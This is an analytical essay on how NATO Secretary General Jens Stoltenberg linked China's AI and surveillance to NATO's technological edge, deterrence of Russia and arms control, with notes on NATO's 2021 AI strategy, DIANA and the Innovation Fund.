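# Jens Stoltenberg on AI, deterrence and technological competition with China and Russia

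## Stoltenberg's office and the terms of his argument

Jens Stoltenberg is a Norwegian economist and Labour Party politician who served as Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of European and North American countries, from October 2014 to October 2024. In office, he repeatedly argued that China's heavy investment in artificial intelligence (AI), and its use of AI to watch its own people, challenged the security and values of NATO's members. He also argued that the alliance had to keep its lead in military technology. NATO's members had no common position on China's rise when he took office, but by the time he left they had named China as a challenge in their main strategy document.

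Stoltenberg had twice been Norway's prime minister before he went to NATO, according to Dingsøyr's *Tilbake i gjørma* (2026). EATA's *Decision-making and leadership*, an Estonian guide to the alliance, dates his start to 1 October 2014. Member governments initially appoint a Secretary General for four years, and they extended his term four times, according to NATO. He had agreed to lead the Munich Security Conference after NATO, but in January 2025 Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre asked him to become finance minister instead. In September 2026 he chose to stay in that job and take only a co-chair's role in Munich, according to *Stoltenberg will be sticking around* (Norway's News in English, 2026). He presented the 2027 state budget on 7 October, according to Stortinget's *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (2026), and Fossen's *Stoltenberg slår tilbake mot milliardærene* (2026) still called him finance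 minister on 15 November. Any comments he has made about China since early 2025 have therefore been as a Norwegian minister, with no mandate from the alliance.

### What a Secretary General can do

NATO's Secretary General is the alliance's chief spokesperson, runs its International Staff, and chairs the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments make decisions. He can put a subject on the Council's agenda and mediate when members disagree, but only the governments can decide. They decide by consensus, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, so a single determined objector can hold up a decision.

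Stoltenberg's office also had almost no troops or money of its own. According to NATO, the alliance has very few permanent forces, and members contribute troops to an operation voluntarily. National governments and parliaments set defence budgets. So when Stoltenberg called for more investment in AI, he was asking some thirty governments to spend their own money.

An exchange in June 2021 shows the limits of Stoltenberg's office. He wanted NATO members to pay for more of the alliance's work from common funds. At a press conference before that month's summit, a German reporter asked whether his call for common funding of operations had been dropped, and how he meant to win over France, the most reluctant member. Stoltenberg (2021), in *Pre-Summit press conference*, answered neither question directly, but said he was confident that leaders would agree on the importance of common funding.

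His real power lay in setting the agenda. The best example is NATO 2030, the reform programme that included much of his case on technology. At a meeting in December 2019, the leaders invited him to propose a "forward-looking reflection process" on the alliance's future. The G7 Information Centre's list of summit commitments shows that even this proposal needed the Council's agreement before it went to foreign ministers. He set out his priorities in June 2020, including innovation and critical technologies, and the leaders adopted the finished agenda a year later. It is hard to tell how much of it they would have adopted without him, because they had already agreed a plan for work on new technologies at the 2019 meeting.

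### Deterrence, edge and disruptive technologies

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction*, a 2021 survey of the idea's history, describes it as one party convincing another that the likely losses from taking a step will exceed the expected gains. In 1961 the American scholar Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to do this. In deterrence by denial, the defender has forces good enough that the opponent expects an attack to fail. In deterrence by punishment, the opponent may expect to take the territory but also expects to suffer more than the territory is worth. During the Cold War, Freedman writes, strategists came to associate denial with NATO's conventional forces and punishment above all with the threat of nuclear weapons.

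After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO agreed to station small multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states. They were too small to stop a Russian invasion but served as a "tripwire", meaning that an attack on them would bring in the rest of the alliance, which would later punish Russia. Kusti Salm, the top civil servant in Estonia's defence ministry, called this approach "politically obsolete" in remarks that Defense One (2022) reported. He argued that by the time a larger force arrived, Russia would have destroyed cities and killed civilians, and NATO would face the harder task of liberating land it had failed to defend. He wanted denial, with enough troops in place to push back an attack quickly.

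NATO's current strategy has both elements. In the Strategic Concept, the alliance's main statement of the threats it faces and its tasks, NATO (2022) promised combat-ready forces in place to deny an adversary any opportunity for aggression. In the passage on nuclear weapons, it also promised to impose costs that would "far outweigh the benefits" an adversary could hope for. Better technology can serve either purpose. Freedman notes that as conventional weapons became more accurate at long range, states could use them for selective punishment as well as defence.

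Stoltenberg's case is hard to test because, when no attack comes, deterrence may have worked or the opponent may never have meant to attack. Freedman raises this doubt and adds that a threat's effect depends as much on how the other side perceives it as on what its maker intends. An advantage in technology may therefore be real and measurable without anyone being able to show that it prevented a war.

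"Technological edge" is NATO's phrase for having better military technology than any likely opponent. At their 2019 London summit, NATO leaders promised to maintain it "while preserving our values and norms", as quoted by Army Technology. Speaking to GLOBSEC, a security conference, in 2020, Stoltenberg gave two examples of work meant to sustain it, according to NATO's transcript: the next generation of early-warning aircraft, and autonomous vessels for clearing sea mines. Such vessels give a navy an edge over one that must risk a crew in a minefield.

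NATO can lose its technological edge even while its own equipment improves every year, if a rival's improves faster. So in Stoltenberg's argument, another country's research spending could count as a security problem even if that country threatened no attack.

An alliance also has to make its members' equipment work together, which NATO calls interoperability. This is less of a problem for a single state. At GLOBSEC, Stoltenberg gave the example of two ships from different member countries sailing side by side. If their radar and tracking systems cannot communicate, he said, "they may as well be in different oceans." A country that moves ahead of its allies with its own AI systems could create the same incompatibility, so he asked for common standards as well as more money.

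The last term is "emerging and disruptive technologies", NATO's name for new technologies with military uses. The leaders' 2019 plan covered seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. NATO added materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, in 2022. In 2023 it added communications networks and dropped data as a separate area, which leaves nine, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*. Drones are one example of a disruptive technology. They have changed fighting so much that in 2026 NATO members announced more than $40 billion of investment over five years in detecting and stopping them.

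Many of these technologies come from civilian companies. Stoltenberg told GLOBSEC that the military industry used to drive technological change, but the civilian sector increasingly does. This meant that NATO had to court firms that had never sold to an army, and that a rival's commercial success could turn into military strength.

### How China became NATO's business

NATO's previous Strategic Concept, *Active Engagement, Modern Defence*, adopted by its leaders in Lisbon in 2010, judged the threat of a conventional attack on NATO territory to be low and said the alliance considered no country an adversary. It called for "a true strategic partnership" with Russia. Its examples of worrying technology were laser weapons, electronic warfare and ways of blocking access to space, and did not include AI. China was "not mentioned with a single word", as Stoltenberg said at the 2021 press conference.

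He had explained the silence at GLOBSEC the year before, saying that NATO began as a response to the Soviet Union and that until recently its members had regarded China's rise as "something beyond our agenda, our responsibility". That changed in London in December 2019, when NATO's leaders included a single sentence on China in the *London Declaration* (2019). They recognised that China's growing influence and policies presented "both opportunities and challenges that we need to address together as an Alliance". This was the first time a NATO summit declaration had acknowledged challenges from China's rise, as DW reported in *NATO recognizes China 'challenges' for the first time* (2019).

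The wording hardened in the Strategic Concept that NATO leaders adopted in Madrid in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They declared that China's "stated ambitions and coercive policies challenge our interests, security and values." They accused China of cyber operations against members, secrecy about its military build-up, and seeking to control key technological and industrial sectors, but said they remained "open to constructive engagement" with it. They used much stronger language about Russia, calling it "the most significant and direct threat to Allies' security" and saying they could not rule out an attack on a member's territory.

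The difference between "threat" and "challenge" matters because governments bargained over this text, and "challenge" was a word all thirty could agree to. The United States had pressed for more attention to China, while some allies were reluctant to look away from Europe, according to Cambodianess' *In first, NATO lays out 'challenges' from China*.

The 2022 text also omits the link between China, AI and the surveillance of citizens, which was central to Stoltenberg's own case. Its two paragraphs on China mention neither AI nor surveillance. In a separate paragraph on emerging and disruptive technologies, the leaders wrote that "technological primacy increasingly influences success on the battlefield", but they named no country.

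### Speeches, answers and agreed texts

The several kinds of evidence for Stoltenberg's views are not equally strong. An agreed text such as the Strategic Concept is good evidence of what every member would accept but poor evidence of what he thought, since it would read the same if he had wanted stronger or milder wording.

Prepared speeches come closer to Stoltenberg's own views, but a Secretary General speaks for the member countries, and his speeches are partly the work of an institution. In his GLOBSEC address, Stoltenberg said that "bytes and big data" were coming to define conflict as much as "bullets and battleships". Later in 2020 his deputy, Mircea Geoană, used almost the same words in a speech, followed by the same examples of early-warning aircraft and minesweeping. The two men were probably working from shared drafts. A polished phrase in a prepared speech is therefore weak evidence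 of what Stoltenberg himself believed, though a theme he returned to year after year is better evidence.

His answers to questions are the most revealing. In the prepared part of the GLOBSEC address, he said only that the challenge to NATO's technological dominance came from "those who do not share our values". When a Mexican researcher then asked him about the risk of conflict with Russia or China, he named China and listed AI among its investments. Questions also shape answers, so it helps to check who raised a subject first. At the 2021 press conference, a Norwegian reporter asked about arms control for cyber, AI and autonomous systems, and Stoltenberg himself brought up facial recognition.

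Stoltenberg's memoir of his NATO years became a bestseller in Norway in 2025. It can describe motives and private conversations that no transcript contains, but he wrote it knowing how events turned out, and the invasion of Ukraine makes any earlier warning about authoritarian powers look wiser. The transcripts from 2019 and 2020 are safer evidence of what he believed in those years.

The warning that the West may face a new "Sputnik moment" comes from speeches by Geoană, a Romanian, though it is easy to credit to Stoltenberg. The phrase refers to the satellite with which the Soviet Union surprised the United States in 1957. One online NATO transcript does not name the speaker, but he calls himself a Romanian and mentions Stoltenberg as someone else. A NATO news item (2020) confirms that the speaker was Geoană, addressing HumanAIze, an online forum on AI, on 28 September 2020. The item quotes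 a sentence found in the transcript.

Geoană (2020) used the image again in *Keynote speech* on 25 November 2020, when he told a private-sector audience that NATO could not risk being outpaced by Russia and China. The speech also included the borrowed line about bytes and battleships.

Geoană's (2022) *Keynote speech*, given on 25 October 2022, is the most likely of the three to mislead readers, because its subject is so close to Stoltenberg's. Geoană said China was investing "vast sums" in AI to dominate the near future, and warned that freedom itself would be at stake if authoritarian ideals prevailed. One copy from NATO does not name the speaker and ends with good wishes on behalf of Secretary General Stoltenberg, so a hasty reader could take the speech for Stoltenberg's, but the dated version names Geoană.

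## What he said about China, AI and surveillance

Stoltenberg made two claims about China and AI, often in the same answer. The first, about security, was that AI in weapons changes warfare and erodes NATO's lead. The second, about values, was that China's surveillance of its own people shows what kind of power is gaining that lead. He usually added that China was not an adversary. The two claims rest on different premises, and he began making them at different times.

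### From missiles to AI

On 3 December 2019, the eve of the London summit, Stoltenberg voiced concern about China's new long-range missiles, which he said could reach Europe and the United States, according to an AFP report in SpaceWar. He also said China had the world's second-largest defence budget, but insisted that he did not want to make an adversary of Beijing.

Stoltenberg had added AI to the list by 8 June 2020, when he launched NATO 2030 at an online event. The American foreign-policy analyst Karen Donfried asked whether NATO saw China as the new enemy, and he said it did not. In a later answer he said China led in investment in many advanced technologies, including "parts of Artificial Intelligence", according to NATO's transcript. This claim was fairly narrow, since it concerned investment in only some areas of AI.

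Three weeks later, Stoltenberg raised surveillance in a speech to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg. He said that China did not share NATO's values, citing its use of AI and facial recognition "to monitor and control Chinese citizens". He also cited Hong Kong's new security law, the detention of Uighurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) and trade sanctions on Australia, which had called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. He saw these as a pattern of "authoritarian behaviour at home and increased assertiveness and bullying abroad".

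Stoltenberg discussed AI in weapons at GIGA only after his prepared speech, when the institute's president, Amrita Narlikar, asked about hypersonic missiles, which are extremely fast and can manoeuvre in flight. He replied that NATO no longer always had the technological edge and that China was "actually leading in some technologies". According to NATO's transcript, he said hypersonic weapons, autonomous systems, drones and facial recognition could together change warfare at least as fundamentally as the Industrial Revolution had.

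At GLOBSEC that October, he listed AI alongside missiles and nuclear weapons among China's investments. But he opened the same answer by saying that NATO saw no imminent threat of attack on any member, and he repeated that NATO did not regard China as an enemy or an adversary, according to NATO's transcript. He was warning about what China would be able to do, and did not claim that it planned to attack.

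His fullest statement came on 18 January 2021, in an online talk to students at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. They asked how NATO should deal with China and whether NATO 2030 might antagonise it. He began with the benefits of China's rise, including growth in Europe and hundreds of millions of people escaping poverty. He then said that for centuries the world's strongest power, first Britain and then the United States, had shared "our values", but that China, which did not share them, would soon have the largest economy.

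He then described censorship, internet monitoring and "social points" that reward some behaviour and punish the rest. He said China was using new technology to control its people "in a way we have never seen before". Later in the same answer, according to NATO's transcript, he said China led in many technologies that would matter for future weapons, including AI and facial recognition. He thus used facial recognition as evidence for both claims. He had not mentioned Chinese AI or Chinese surveillance in his prepared speech that day.

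### The Brussels summit of June 2021

A week before NATO's 2021 summit, Stoltenberg told the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that China "is not an adversary" (Malloy, 2021, *Secretary General Stoltenberg explains why NATO is getting serious about cyber*). On 13 June he told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that China used modern technology to monitor its population (AFP, 2021, *NATO members need stronger China policy*). According to NATO's transcript of his remarks on arriving at the summit the next morning, he named the technology as "social media, and facial recognition". He listed it alongside China's nuclear build-up, its conduct in the South China Sea and its crackdown in Hong Kong, and concluded, "All of this matters for our security."

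That evening, after the leaders had met, Stoltenberg read out a prepared statement (*Press conference*, 2021). The passage on China covered its growing nuclear arsenal, its secrecy about military modernisation, its military cooperation with Russia and its use of disinformation. The passage did not mention AI or surveillance. Later, he announced an accelerator and an investment fund for start-ups working on new technologies, but did not connect either with China.

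AI was a small part of the statement, but Stoltenberg brought it up himself when he took questions. A reporter asked whether there was a "line" that China would have to cross to go from "systemic challenge", the leaders' agreed phrase, to "adversary". The question, as reported, had nothing to do with technology. Stoltenberg said NATO was "not in the business of defining exact lines", then said that China was investing in autonomous systems, facial recognition and AI and "putting them into different weapon systems", according to South China Morning Post's *Nato says China presents ‘systemic challenges’ and vows to counter its rise*.

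Stoltenberg probably left out AI surveillance on 14 June because he was reporting what thirty governments had just agreed more than setting out his own priorities. His sentence about Chinese policies that "stand in contrast to the fundamental values" of NATO's founding treaty is almost identical to one in the leaders' declaration. He had included AI surveillance in a prepared speech at GIGA, where he had no new declaration to present.

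### From the Nordic Council to the war in Ukraine

Stoltenberg made his strongest comment on surveillance in an autumn 2021 interview with the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. He said China's rulers used technology to control their people "in a way that no other regime has ever been able to do", as quoted in NewsInEnglish.no's *Tough talk against China and Russia*.

On 3 November he spoke in Copenhagen to the Nordic Council, a body of parliamentarians from the Nordic countries. In his prepared speech he called China a great power that "oppresses, monitors and controls its own people", according to NATO's transcript, but did not mention AI. In the debate afterwards, which was in Norwegian, he separated his two worries about China more clearly than he usually did (*Jens Stoltenberg (Svar på replik)*). He said China's growth concerned him because it was becoming a power that could affect NATO's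 security, and because it "simply" did not believe in the same values. He wanted to stop China from acquiring NATO's technological lead the easy way, by taking its technology. He also said he was surprised that so few people had marched for Hong Kong, when his own generation had marched against the coup in Chile and arrests in the Soviet Union.

Eleven minutes later, in another *Jens Stoltenberg (Svar på replik)*, Stoltenberg (2021) said that people had not understood what industry meant for war until hundreds of thousands had died in the trenches of the First World War. He feared a similar failure to understand weapons that combine AI, autonomous drones and facial recognition. He also said there was an "acute danger" that possible opponents would get ahead in these technologies.

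In a speech at Keio University in Tokyo on 1 February 2023, Stoltenberg said the war in Ukraine showed that events in Europe affect East Asia and vice versa, as quoted in Inquirer's *Nato chief stresses importance of Indo-Pacific partners amid security tensions* (2023). He described China and Russia as leading an "authoritarian pushback" against the international order, though he still said that NATO did not regard China as an adversary, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Two months later he proposed talks with China on rules for the military use of AI, according to The Japan Times (2023).

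In June 2024, speaking at the Wilson Center in Washington, he accused China of "fueling the largest armed conflict in Europe since World War II". He said that 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics over the previous two years had come from China, and that China was also working to improve Russia's satellites. "Beijing cannot have it both ways", he said, and allies should at some point impose consequences, according to RFE/RL (2024). This complaint was far more specific than his earlier ones because it concerned identifiable goods that were helping Russia fight Ukraine. Later that month he repeated his older theme, telling a Japanese newspaper that China was a challenge to NATO's values, as Sakai (2024) reported in *NATO’s Stoltenberg calls for boosting ties in Asia*.

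### What each claim needs

The security claim rests on three premises. The first is that AI and related technologies will change warfare when armies build them into weapons. The second is that China is investing heavily in these technologies and already leads in some. Stoltenberg also told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that China aimed to lead the world in autonomous weapons, AI and face recognition, according to ScandAsia's *NATO sees China as security challenge*. The third premise is that NATO's safety depends on its technological edge, which a rival can erode without threatening an attack.

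This argument leaves a gap between investing in a technology and having weapons that work. A country can lead the world in AI research or facial recognition and still have an army that cannot use either well in battle. Stoltenberg claimed that China was closing this gap by taking these technologies and "putting them into different weapon systems", but he named no weapon.

Stoltenberg also argued from values. His premises were that China uses AI to monitor and control its citizens, that it rejects democracy and the rule of law, and that a state that acts this way at home will also bully other countries. It follows that NATO's members should care which country leads in technology, and should worry more if it is China than if it is, say, Japan. This is a reasonable concern for an alliance whose founding treaty commits it to democracy, and it does not depend on any forecast of war.

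Stoltenberg often went further and treated surveillance as a security matter in itself, as when he said on the morning of the summit that "all of this" mattered for security. That argument needs another step to connect cameras in a Chinese city, which do not threaten Norway or Canada, with China's power or its conduct abroad.

China's surveillance at home may be connected to its behaviour abroad. Stoltenberg argued that domestic repression and foreign coercion go together, and his favourite example came from his time as Norway's prime minister. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, China froze political contacts and blocked trade. He told the story at GIGA, at Sciences Po and at the Nordic Council. Together with the cases of Australia and of the Canadians whom China detained, it is decent evidence that China punishes countries that offend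 it. But China did not threaten force in any of these cases. It could also have punished Norway without surveillance technology, and none of the cases shows that surveillance made the coercion more likely.

The other possible connection is technical: the data, companies and skills behind police surveillance might also produce better weapons, and so strengthen China's armed forces directly. Stoltenberg habitually listed facial recognition under both headings, which suggests something like this, but he did not explain how the transfer would work. Matching a pedestrian's face to an identity-card photograph is also a different task from finding a camouflaged soldier. The behavioural argument is therefore better developed, although it supports a conclusion about trade and diplomatic pressure more than one about war.

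### Objections and his replies

Beijing replied that he was exaggerating. The day after the 2021 summit, China's mission to the European Union called NATO's declaration a "slander of China's peaceful development" and "the continuation of a Cold War mentality", according to an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2021). After the Nordic Council speech, the Chinese embassy in Denmark accused him of "ideological prejudice" and said China's military investment was necessary for its own security, according to Zhou in *Nato chief’s criticism of China showed ideological prejudice, Beijing says*. During his 2023 Asian tour, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said the Asia-Pacific was "not a battlefield for geopolitical competition", as Wang and Zhao (2023) quote her in *NATO tricks require high vigilance*.

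Stoltenberg usually replied that China was not an adversary and that NATO was not entering a new Cold War. In the *Aftenposten* interview, he denied feeding a "negative spiral" and said that NATO's real mistake had been to ignore China until 2019. There is no reason to think he was insincere, but "not an adversary" was also what the members could agree on. At the 2021 summit, British prime minister Boris Johnson said he did not think anyone at the table wanted a new cold war with China, and Hungary's Viktor Orbán warned against one. When a German politician pointed out at GIGA that Washington already seemed to treat China as an adversary, Stoltenberg talked about partners in Asia and investment in technology, then repeated that China was not an adversary.

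He also weakened his reply by calling China "totally different from the Soviet Union" and then comparing the two. He said the Soviet economy had peaked at 60 per cent of America's, while China's was already larger than America's in purchasing power, and that China was technologically much closer to NATO than the Soviet Union had ever been. A Chinese official could fairly take this to mean that China was a more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been.

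The charge of exaggeration is stronger on military spending. AFP noted in its report on the 2021 exchange that China's budget was the second largest in the world but less than a third of America's. Stoltenberg regularly cited the ranking, which does not show how large the gap was. He also regularly told audiences that NATO's members had half of the world's military might, though he said this to argue for unity. These figures count against any suggestion that China was about to overtake the alliance as a whole. They are much weaker evidence against his narrower claim about AI, because a country can spend less overall and still lead in one technology.

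The objection from inside the alliance, most closely associated with France, was that NATO exists to defend Europe and North America, and China is in neither. Even Canada's Justin Trudeau, who wanted the allies to pay attention to China, conceded in 2021 that they were "much more Atlantic than Pacific".

Stoltenberg told the students in Paris that this was a misunderstanding of his proposal. "NATO is not going to move into the South China Sea", he said, but China "is coming closer to us". He was referring to China's activity in cyberspace, the Arctic and Africa, its investment in Europe's infrastructure, and its missiles that can reach every NATO member. He had been making this point since at least June 2020, when he told a German newspaper that China was approaching "Europe's doorstep" (DW, *NATO must pay attention to China, Stoltenberg says*, 2020).

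This answer works well for missiles, networks and ports, which affect NATO territory wherever their owner is. It does not cover the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which takes place in China and was not on his list of ways China was coming closer. It partly covers AI in Chinese weapons, which matters to Europe if those weapons can reach Europe or if China passes the technology to Russia. By 2024, his evidence on microelectronics had made the second possibility much more credible.

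A last difficulty for the values claim is that police forces in NATO countries, including the United States and Britain, also use facial recognition, so the technology alone does not set China apart. Stoltenberg's wording mostly allowed for this, because he objected to the scale of the monitoring and its use for political control. The claim therefore depends on differences in law and purpose, such as whether a court can stop the police from using a system and whether they use it against people for their opinions or religion.

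Stoltenberg acknowledged to the Nordic Council that building these technologies into weapons was something "we are already doing", in NATO as well as elsewhere. He said the alliance should keep its lead and also work for ethical standards and arms control.

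## How he connected AI with deterring Russia and with arms control

Stoltenberg often said that NATO's technological edge kept its members safe and that NATO had to deter Russia, but he seldom connected the two. When he talked about AI, he usually had China in mind as the rival.

### Russia and the technological edge

Stoltenberg (2019), in *Speech*, came closest to connecting AI with deterring Russia and with arms control when he addressed parliamentarians from NATO countries in London in October 2019. He said that throughout NATO's history, "our deterrence and defence has depended on maintaining our technological edge". But he named China as the rival, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. He had discussed Russia earlier in the speech, in the part on arms control, where he said it had broken the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

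At GLOBSEC a year later, he said that technological dominance had "always been key to NATO's success". He also gave this technological edge as one of three reasons to keep spending on defence during the pandemic, according to NATO's transcript. The others were that the original threats remained and that soldiers had helped civilians cope with COVID-19. In a later answer, he listed Russia's new nuclear and hypersonic weapons but mentioned AI only when he turned to China.

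The NATO 2030 agenda also listed the subjects separately. When Stoltenberg read out its eight parts in June 2021, "deterrence and defence" came second and the technological edge fourth. This is weak evidence by itself, because any agenda needs headings. That September, however, when a questioner at an arms control conference in Copenhagen asked him directly about the edge, he said only that it had "always helped to keep us safe". Denmark's foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, was the one who said the edge was the basis for deterring others. He added that NATO had to stop opponents from reaching the point where they "start to think that they can challenge our Alliance", according to NATO's transcript.

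Stoltenberg made his most direct statement about Russia and AI four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, at the signing of an investment fund for new technology. In *Remarks* (2022), he said that Russia and China were challenging NATO's lead "in everything from Artificial Intelligence to space technologies", but he gave no example of Russian AI.

He then went back to listing AI separately from deterrence. In October 2023 he told defence companies that NATO needed them to support Ukraine, strengthen deterrence and maintain the technological edge. He mentioned AI only under the last of these, according to NATO. In Berlin the next month he described a Russian cyber attack that had cut communications for Ukraine's police, army and intelligence services, but he did not mention AI, according to NATO's transcript. Ukrinform's *Stoltenberg* reported that he praised Ukraine's arms industry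 for innovating "at lightning speed", from drones to de-mining. In February 2024, when he warned of a standoff with Russia that might last decades, he said the best deterrent was to arm Ukraine and expand NATO's own forces. "Deterrence only works if it is credible," he said, according to Euromaidan Press' *Stoltenberg warns NATO* (2024). He asked Europe to rebuild its arms industry faster.

Stoltenberg himself said that AI is changing warfare, that NATO's deterrence depends on its edge, that Russia is among those challenging that edge, and that Moscow must not misjudge NATO's readiness to fight. He did not say in any of these remarks that NATO's AI would lead Russia's rulers to expect an attack to fail, although that is a natural inference from them.

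### What the missing step requires

An illustration with invented numbers helps here. Suppose an attacker gains 100 from success, loses 60 from failure, and gets zero by staying at peace. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected result of attacking is

100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60.

At a 50% chance of success the result is +20, and the attack looks worthwhile. If the defender adopts software that finds targets faster and cuts the chance to 30%, the result is −12, and the attacker should not attack. If the chance fell only to 40%, the defender would have a better army but would still face an attack, because the break-even point is 37.5%.

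That is deterrence by denial. In deterrence by punishment, NATO instead threatens to impose a further loss whatever happens on the battlefield. If that loss were 30, an attack with a 50% chance of success would be worth −10.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes his chance of success to be. If new software has cut that chance from 50% to 30% but the attacker still thinks it is 50%, he attacks. The software may then help the defender win the war, but it will not have prevented it. Stoltenberg made this point about cyber attacks in May 2019, when he said that for deterrence to have full effect "potential attackers must know" that NATO could respond outside cyberspace, according to NATO. He made it again about troops at Keio University in 2023, when he explained that NATO had reinforced its eastern members on the day of the invasion to remove room for "miscalculation in Moscow",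 according to NATO's transcript.

AI is harder to use as a deterrent than troops are, because Russia can see a battalion in Estonia from a satellite but not how well a targeting program works. If NATO demonstrated the program, it might also show Russia how to defeat it.

New defensive systems can also give an attacker a reason to strike before they arrive. Suppose he expects his chances to be 50% this year and 30% once the defender has the new systems. Attacking now is worth +20 to him, while attacking later would be worth −12, which is worse than peace at zero. If he expected the odds to stay at 50%, he could wait. Peace can also be worth less than zero. A ruler who values peace at −20, perhaps because a neighbour is slipping out of his control, does better to attack even at 30%, since −12 is better than −20.

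A defender therefore benefits most from improvements that arrive quickly and that the opponent can see. Most of the AI measures NATO adopted under Stoltenberg were slow and hard to see.

### The AI strategy

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO. The U.S. Air Force's *NATO Secretary General Details Agenda for Defense Meeting* reported that Stoltenberg had said beforehand that the strategy would bring AI into areas such as data analysis, imagery and cyber defence. In NATO's published summary, ministers set out four aims without naming Russia or China: to encourage responsible use, to speed up adoption, to protect the members' own AI, and to guard against malicious use by others.

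They also committed their governments to six principles for military AI:

| Principle | What members promised |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law |
| Responsibility and accountability | To use judgment and care, with a human clearly responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | To make systems understandable enough for others to review |
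| Reliability | To define what each system is for, and to test it for that use throughout its life |
| Governability | To detect unintended behaviour and be able to switch a system off |
| Bias mitigation | To minimise unintended bias in systems and data |

Governments mostly apply these principles to themselves. They test and certify systems nationally or through NATO, which promised to assess the risks before deploying its own AI. The summary contains no penalty for a member that does not follow them, and ministers qualified several of the promises with the word "appropriate". In London in 2019 Stoltenberg had asked how to deal with weapons that could "locate, identify and kill with no human interaction". The ministers answered him only in part, requiring a responsible human and a way to switch the system off but not banning such weapons.

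NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, three months before Stoltenberg left office. The revision kept the principles and addressed generative AI, which produces text and images, and its use in disinformation.

The principles were also meant to help allied forces work together. Stoltenberg's example at GLOBSEC of two ships that cannot exchange radar data applies even more to AI, because AI systems depend on data. If a Norwegian sensor spots a missile launcher and a Polish battery is in range, the battery can fire only if its software can read the sensor's data and Polish officers trust the program that identified the target. Common data formats make the data readable. Common testing rules help build that trust, which is one reason ministers described the principles as a baseline for interoperability. Without interoperability, each member's technological advantage would benefit only that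 member, and Russia would face a weaker alliance than its members' separate inventories suggest.

### DIANA and the Innovation Fund

At the June 2021 summit, NATO leaders agreed to create two bodies for start-ups. One, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), gives innovators places to develop and test their products. In 2022 its network had more than 9 accelerator sites, which help young companies grow, and more than 63 test centres, according to NATO. By March 2024 Stoltenberg expected the network to pass 200 sites soon, according to NATO's transcript. DIANA covered several fields, including AI.

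The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion to buy stakes in young companies and other technology funds over 15 years. Twenty-two countries signed up in June 2022, but the United States, Canada and France did not. According to Fox News, 24 of NATO's 32 members backed the fund by the time it announced its first four direct investments in 2024, all in European companies.

The fund's billion euros over 15 years comes to about €67 million a year for the whole alliance. By Stoltenberg's count in October 2023, the European members and Canada had added $450 billion to their defence spending since 2014, some 400 times the size of the fund. The fund and DIANA can help a company survive until an army wants its product, but they cannot make the army buy it. Stoltenberg expected the fund to produce results "in the decades to come". Neither body could have changed Russia's view of its chances in 2022, and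 whether they change it later depends on what national defence ministries order.

### Arms control without anything to count

Stoltenberg wanted limits on the same technologies he urged NATO to develop. In the 2019 London speech, he asked how arms control could work when the task was "not counting warheads, but measuring algorithms". Forces News' *NATO Chief* reports that at a later NATO conference in Brussels, he warned that international rules generally did not constrain the military use of AI, cyber tools and biotechnology.

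In June 2021, a Norwegian reporter asked Stoltenberg about AI and arms control, and whether the coming summit would open talks with China or Russia on the subject. Stoltenberg said that future agreements should cover more countries, "especially China", and more kinds of weapon, including those that combine AI with facial recognition. He announced no initiative and acknowledged that working out how to include new technologies was one of the challenges.

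According to NATO's summary (2021), Stoltenberg's three priorities in Copenhagen that September were to preserve the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, to modernise arms control, and to respond when states break treaties. He treated AI as part of modernising arms control and asked members to consider "new rules and standards" for it. When Belgium's ambassador asked how arms control fitted with deterrence, Stoltenberg replied that NATO did not pursue arms control "to be kind or nice". He argued that if both sides hold fewer weapons and can check each other, each can deter the other at lower risk, and that Washington and Moscow had managed this even in the Cold War.

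The argument is sound for nuclear warheads, but it depends on verification, and Stoltenberg was less sure how that would work for AI. Two months later he admitted to the Nordic Council that agreeing on arms control for these weapons was "not easy", and he doubted that people understood how new technologies would shape the arms race (Stoltenberg, 2021).

In a speech to a NATO conference in Washington in April 2023, he said states could not "simply count and limit the number of algorithms" as they would missiles and warheads, according to NATO's transcript. He did not spell out why, but the reasons are fairly clear. A missile silo is large, takes months to build and shows up on satellite photographs. Anyone can copy a program in seconds and hide it on an ordinary computer, and an army can replace it the day after an inspection. The same drone can also switch within hours from a pilot's control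 to choosing its own targets.

So he looked to rules about behaviour. His model was Britain's work at the United Nations on norms for space, including one against using missiles to destroy satellites. For AI he wanted a "gold standard" of responsible use, which NATO had begun to write with its own six principles. When a Danish official asked what the allies could do in practice to engage China, Stoltenberg said the next step was to discuss these principles with Beijing and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road for responsible use". This was more tentative than the offer of a deal that The Japan Times reported. He mentioned regular contact between officials, but no Chinese reply and no date for talks.

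Rules about behaviour can also be hard to verify. Other states can track the debris after a state blows up a satellite, but an outsider may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target of a deadly drone strike. China might also object to starting from a text that NATO had written alone.

### The arms race objection

Critics can argue that Stoltenberg's language contributed to a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive build-up looks threatening to another, which then builds up too. On 20 October 2021, the day before ministers agreed the AI strategy, he said that "authoritarian regimes" were "racing to develop new technologies, from artificial intelligence to autonomous systems", as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Chinese planners could read that statement, and the strategy that followed, as proof that China had to go faster.

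His own point about algorithms makes the worry more serious, because if neither side can count what the other has, each will tend to assume the worst. Software that helps an army find an invader's tanks can also help it to invade. He also wanted to restrict trade. In Copenhagen he stopped short of calling for a return to COCOM, the Cold War system of Western export controls, but he warned against making advanced technology "easily available" to countries that would build weapons with it. China may have trouble telling whether the aim is to prevent war or to hold China back.

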